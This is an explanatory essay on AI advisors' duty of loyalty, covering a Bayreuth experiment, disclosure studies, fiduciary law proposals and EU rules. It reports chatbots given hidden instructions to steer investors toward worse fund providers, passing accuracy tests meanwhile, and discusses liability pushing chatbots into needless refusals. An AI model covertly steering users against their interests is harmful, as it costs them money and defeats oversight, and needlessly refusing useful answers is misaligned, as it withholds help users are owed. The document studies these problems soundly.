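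Manzini and colleagues, who worked at Google, argue that trust in an AI assistant is justified when there is good evidence of competence and alignment with the user's interests. The evidence must cover both the assistant and its developer, because either can fail while the other is sound. A well-meaning developer might train a medical assistant on a forum where laypeople discuss their illnesses, and the assistant might then give convincing but unsafe advice. A holiday assistant might work exactly as its developer intended and favour hotels that have paid for access to the user. Lee and See's 2004 review had already listed a machine's purpose among the bases of trust, but an assistant that books hotels gives its developer many more chances to profit from a hidden purpose.

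Manzini and colleagues would gather the evidence at three levels:

- In the assistant's design, developers would test for safety and study how people actually use it, including whether its manner makes them trust it too much.
- In company practice, developers would publish their principles and test results, and set up review teams independent of the people building the product.
- In outside governance, regulators and auditors would check the company's claims and give users a way to seek redress.

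They concede that the company's own measures may not be enough, because commercial aims compete with users' interests and a company can gain a good reputation by signing a commitment, then break it with few consequences. They leave open how much evidence is sufficient.

### A bank's chatbot and two index funds

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) report an experiment at the University of Bayreuth on what happens when an assistant is competent but its provider's interests differ from the user's. People chose how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two providers of the same index fund. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

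For someone who invests x units each time, the final value is the same market growth multiplied by

(x − 2) × 0.91 with provider A, or (x − 6) × 0.97 with provider B.

With x = 45 these come to 39.1 and 37.8, so A is better, but with x = 100 they come to 89.2 and 91.2, so B is better. The two are equal when x is about 66.7. Whatever the market does, one provider leaves the investor with more money, so the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste for risk.

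Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better provider. Others consulted a GPT-5 mini chatbot with hidden instructions to steer them towards a provider picked at random. Some of them read that the chatbot belonged to their bank, and that another participant representing the bank would get a bonus depending on which provider they chose. Other groups consulted a person who would earn £2.50 if they chose a particular provider.

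| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better provider when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no owner mentioned | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Layperson on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial advisor on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference. If the bank's chatbot promoted each provider equally often, about 63% of its users would choose well, roughly the same as with no advice. The chatbots influenced people more than the laypeople did. The comparison with professional advisors is less certain, because only 200 investors consulted one.

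When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini neutrally about 1,000 investment amounts, it identified the better provider 99% of the time. An accuracy test would therefore have given no warning of the bad advice. Displaying the chatbot's confidence as a percentage would not have been a reliable safeguard either, because whoever writes the hidden instructions can also tell the chatbot how confident to sound. Tests measure a model's accuracy and calibration under particular instructions, and a provider can change those instructions.

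Knowing the subject gave people limited protection against bad advice. Among those who had invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose well without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse provider. People who had invested less had more to gain from honest advice: 28.1% of them chose well without advice, compared with 74% to 86% when a chatbot promoted the better provider.

The disclosure revealed that the bank had an interest but not which provider would earn it the bonus, so investors couldn't tell whether that interest conflicted with their own. More specific disclosures have had mixed results. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 55.5% of people chose a product the chatbot was promoting despite a warning and a "Sponsored" label, only slightly fewer than when neither was shown. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency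 for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive.

### Who would owe the duty

Because disclosure is unreliable, the 2026 proposals would also restrict what providers may do. Genasci Smith and colleagues focus on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel. They would require the companies that train and operate an agent to disclose commercial ties that could influence it, and forbid them from steering users towards their own products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. For example, an agent couldn't quietly book a more expensive partner hotel when a cheaper one had better reviews. The companies would also need users' consent to use their data for anything beyond the task, and before an agent takes certain high-stakes actions.

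*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) extends the duty of loyalty to chatbots that only talk. Erickson argues that a company that designs a chatbot to behave like a trusted advisor takes on an advisor's responsibilities. If a user asked about business loans, a platform funded by payday lenders would have to say so. The chatbot would also have to admit uncertainty and sometimes challenge the user, even if that made people use it less.

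In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), Marks bases the duty on how a system presents itself. A court would look at how the company designed and marketed the system, what the system told users about itself, and how users relied on it. A system sold as a therapist would create stronger duties than one that users treated as a therapist unprompted. The duty of care would match the system's purpose and capabilities, so a "doctor bot" would not owe every duty a doctor owes.

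| Proposal | Who owes the duty | To whom | What creates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Developers and deployers of agents | Users who delegate a task, within that task | New legislation, starting with fields such as health and finance |
| Erickson | Companies that design and deploy chatbots | People who use them | Designing a chatbot to act like an advisor |
| Marks | The deployer | Users whose trust the system invites | A court's findings about presentation and reliance |

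The Stanford brief's rule probably wouldn't cover the Bayreuth chatbot, because it applies only when an agent acts with delegated authority, and the chatbot recommended a provider but bought nothing. Erickson and Marks's proposal would cover the chatbot if it presented itself as the customer's advisor. A rule limited to agents seems too narrow, since advice can do as much harm as a purchase when most people follow it.

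They also disagree about whether courts can act now. Genasci Smith and colleagues think judges are unlikely to impose the duty under agency law, because agency law requires the user to control the agent's actions directly. Marks in effect offers another route, arguing that courts have long recognised fiduciary relationships in new settings by examining the facts. Legislation would be more predictable, but the closest US bill, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

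A duty placed only on the deployer doesn't cover bias introduced by a separate developer. A bank that writes instructions favouring its own funds is clearly responsible. But if the developer had trained the model to favour the developer's partners, the bank might not know. The Stanford brief addresses this by placing the duty on both companies.

### How to show a breach

A user who gets disloyal advice usually has no way to notice. In the Bayreuth experiment, people whose bank chatbot promoted the worse provider rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 3.98 when it promoted the better one. Someone investing 100 units each time would lose about 2% of the fund by choosing the worse provider. Few people would sue over that, but their combined loss could be large at a bank with a million customers. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore don't want to depend on private lawsuits.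 They would also require companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency.

Greubel and colleagues propose that firms check whether a recommended product is dominated, meaning that an equivalent product never leaves the client worse off and sometimes leaves them better off. A firm could recommend a dominated product only if it documented a fact about the client that made that product the better choice. It would also record the alternatives it had considered. An auditor with access to the hidden instructions could also repeat the researchers' test by asking the same model the same questions with and without those instructions.

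These checks would work less well for Nadia's decision about the job. Neither of her options is better in every respect, so the advice alone would rarely prove disloyalty. If a home-care company sponsored the chatbot, an auditor could still look for payments and for instructions to discourage moving her father.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Providers must also enable these people to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

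The EU postponed these rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (updated October 2026), they take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan as examples of high-risk uses. Greubel and colleagues note that the Act's list doesn't expressly include personalised investment advice.

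Making people aware of automation bias may also achieve little. When Li and colleagues told participants that an AI was overconfident, the participants rejected more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite error, giving good advice too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists. Laux and Ruschemeier add in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that by focusing on providers, the Act neglects other causes of automation bias, including the setting in which people use the system.

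A separate rule in the Act, in force since August 2026, generally requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but not whose interests the AI serves. Financial law offers more protection. In the EU, a firm whose chatbot uses a client's circumstances to recommend a particular fund must generally act in the client's best interests, just as if an employee had given the advice. US investment advisers owe fiduciary duties whether or not they use AI, and brokers must follow a best-interest rule that disclosure alone can't satisfy. Part of what the 2026 proposals would require therefore already exists in finance.

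### An American lawsuit over chatbot advice

Nippon Life, an American insurer, is relying on older laws in a dispute about legal advice. It sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March 2026. In its complaint, *Nippon v. OpenAI* (2026), it accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with a contract and abusing the court process. Graciela Dela Torre, a former Nippon employee, had settled a disability claim against the insurer in 2024 (Pierga, *GPT, Esquire*, 2026). Nippon alleges that ChatGPT then encouraged her to reopen the case and helped her file 21 motions (ABA Journal, *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*).

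In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026) and that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse the chatbot (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). The motion was still pending when the company JetStream Security described the case.

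A duty of loyalty would not help Nippon much, because OpenAI would owe it to Dela Torre, Nippon's opponent. Dela Torre might have her own claim under a duty of care if ChatGPT's legal arguments were as poor as Nippon alleges and cost her money.

### Cost, refusals and disclaimers

A duty of loyalty would cost money. Erickson argues that law firms and medical practices manage to bear similar duties, and that AI companies have ample resources. But legal and medical advice are expensive, and a cheap chatbot is most valuable to people who can't afford either. If the duty led banks to withdraw their chatbots, the Bayreuth investors who chose badly on their own would lose the help, though they gained the most from it.

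Liability could also make chatbots refuse more questions. Suppose a right answer helps the user as much as a wrong one harms them. By the C/(B + C) rule, the user should then want any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. If the company must pay for all the harm from a wrong answer but earns only a tenth of the value of a right one, its threshold is 1/1.1, or about 91%. It would do best to withhold answers that are between 50% and 91% likely to be right, although the user would benefit from them on average.

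Erickson accepts that a loyal chatbot would refuse some requests, but wants it to act as an advisor, not a moral authority. If asked about vaping, for example, it could explain the risks and still answer. A needless refusal could also breach the duty of loyalty, but it would be harder to prove than a harmful answer. The incentive to refuse would therefore remain unless regulators also measured refusals.

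Companies might instead keep answering and add a disclaimer that the user is responsible for checking the answers. Marks would not let standard terms of service cancel the duty, because a company could then invite people's trust and refuse the responsibility that comes with it. But a bank could still try to avoid his test by renaming its "advisor" an "information tool" and changing nothing else. To prevent this, a court would have to give more weight to how customers used the tool than to what the bank called it.

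### Whether the duty makes the model an advisor

Genasci Smith and colleagues place the duty of loyalty on companies because software has no legal personality and no assets with which to pay damages. Since a duty on the company doesn't change what the model is, someone who thinks that advising requires values could accept all of these proposals and still deny that the chatbot advises anyone. On that view, the bank is the advisor and gives its advice through the chatbot.

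This may not matter to an investor comparing two fees, who needs accurate information and an assurance that the bank isn't steering them. A duty of loyalty could assure Nadia that nobody had paid for the answer, and a duty of care could assure her that the company had tested the system competently, but she would still have to decide whether the advice about what she owes her father was any good.
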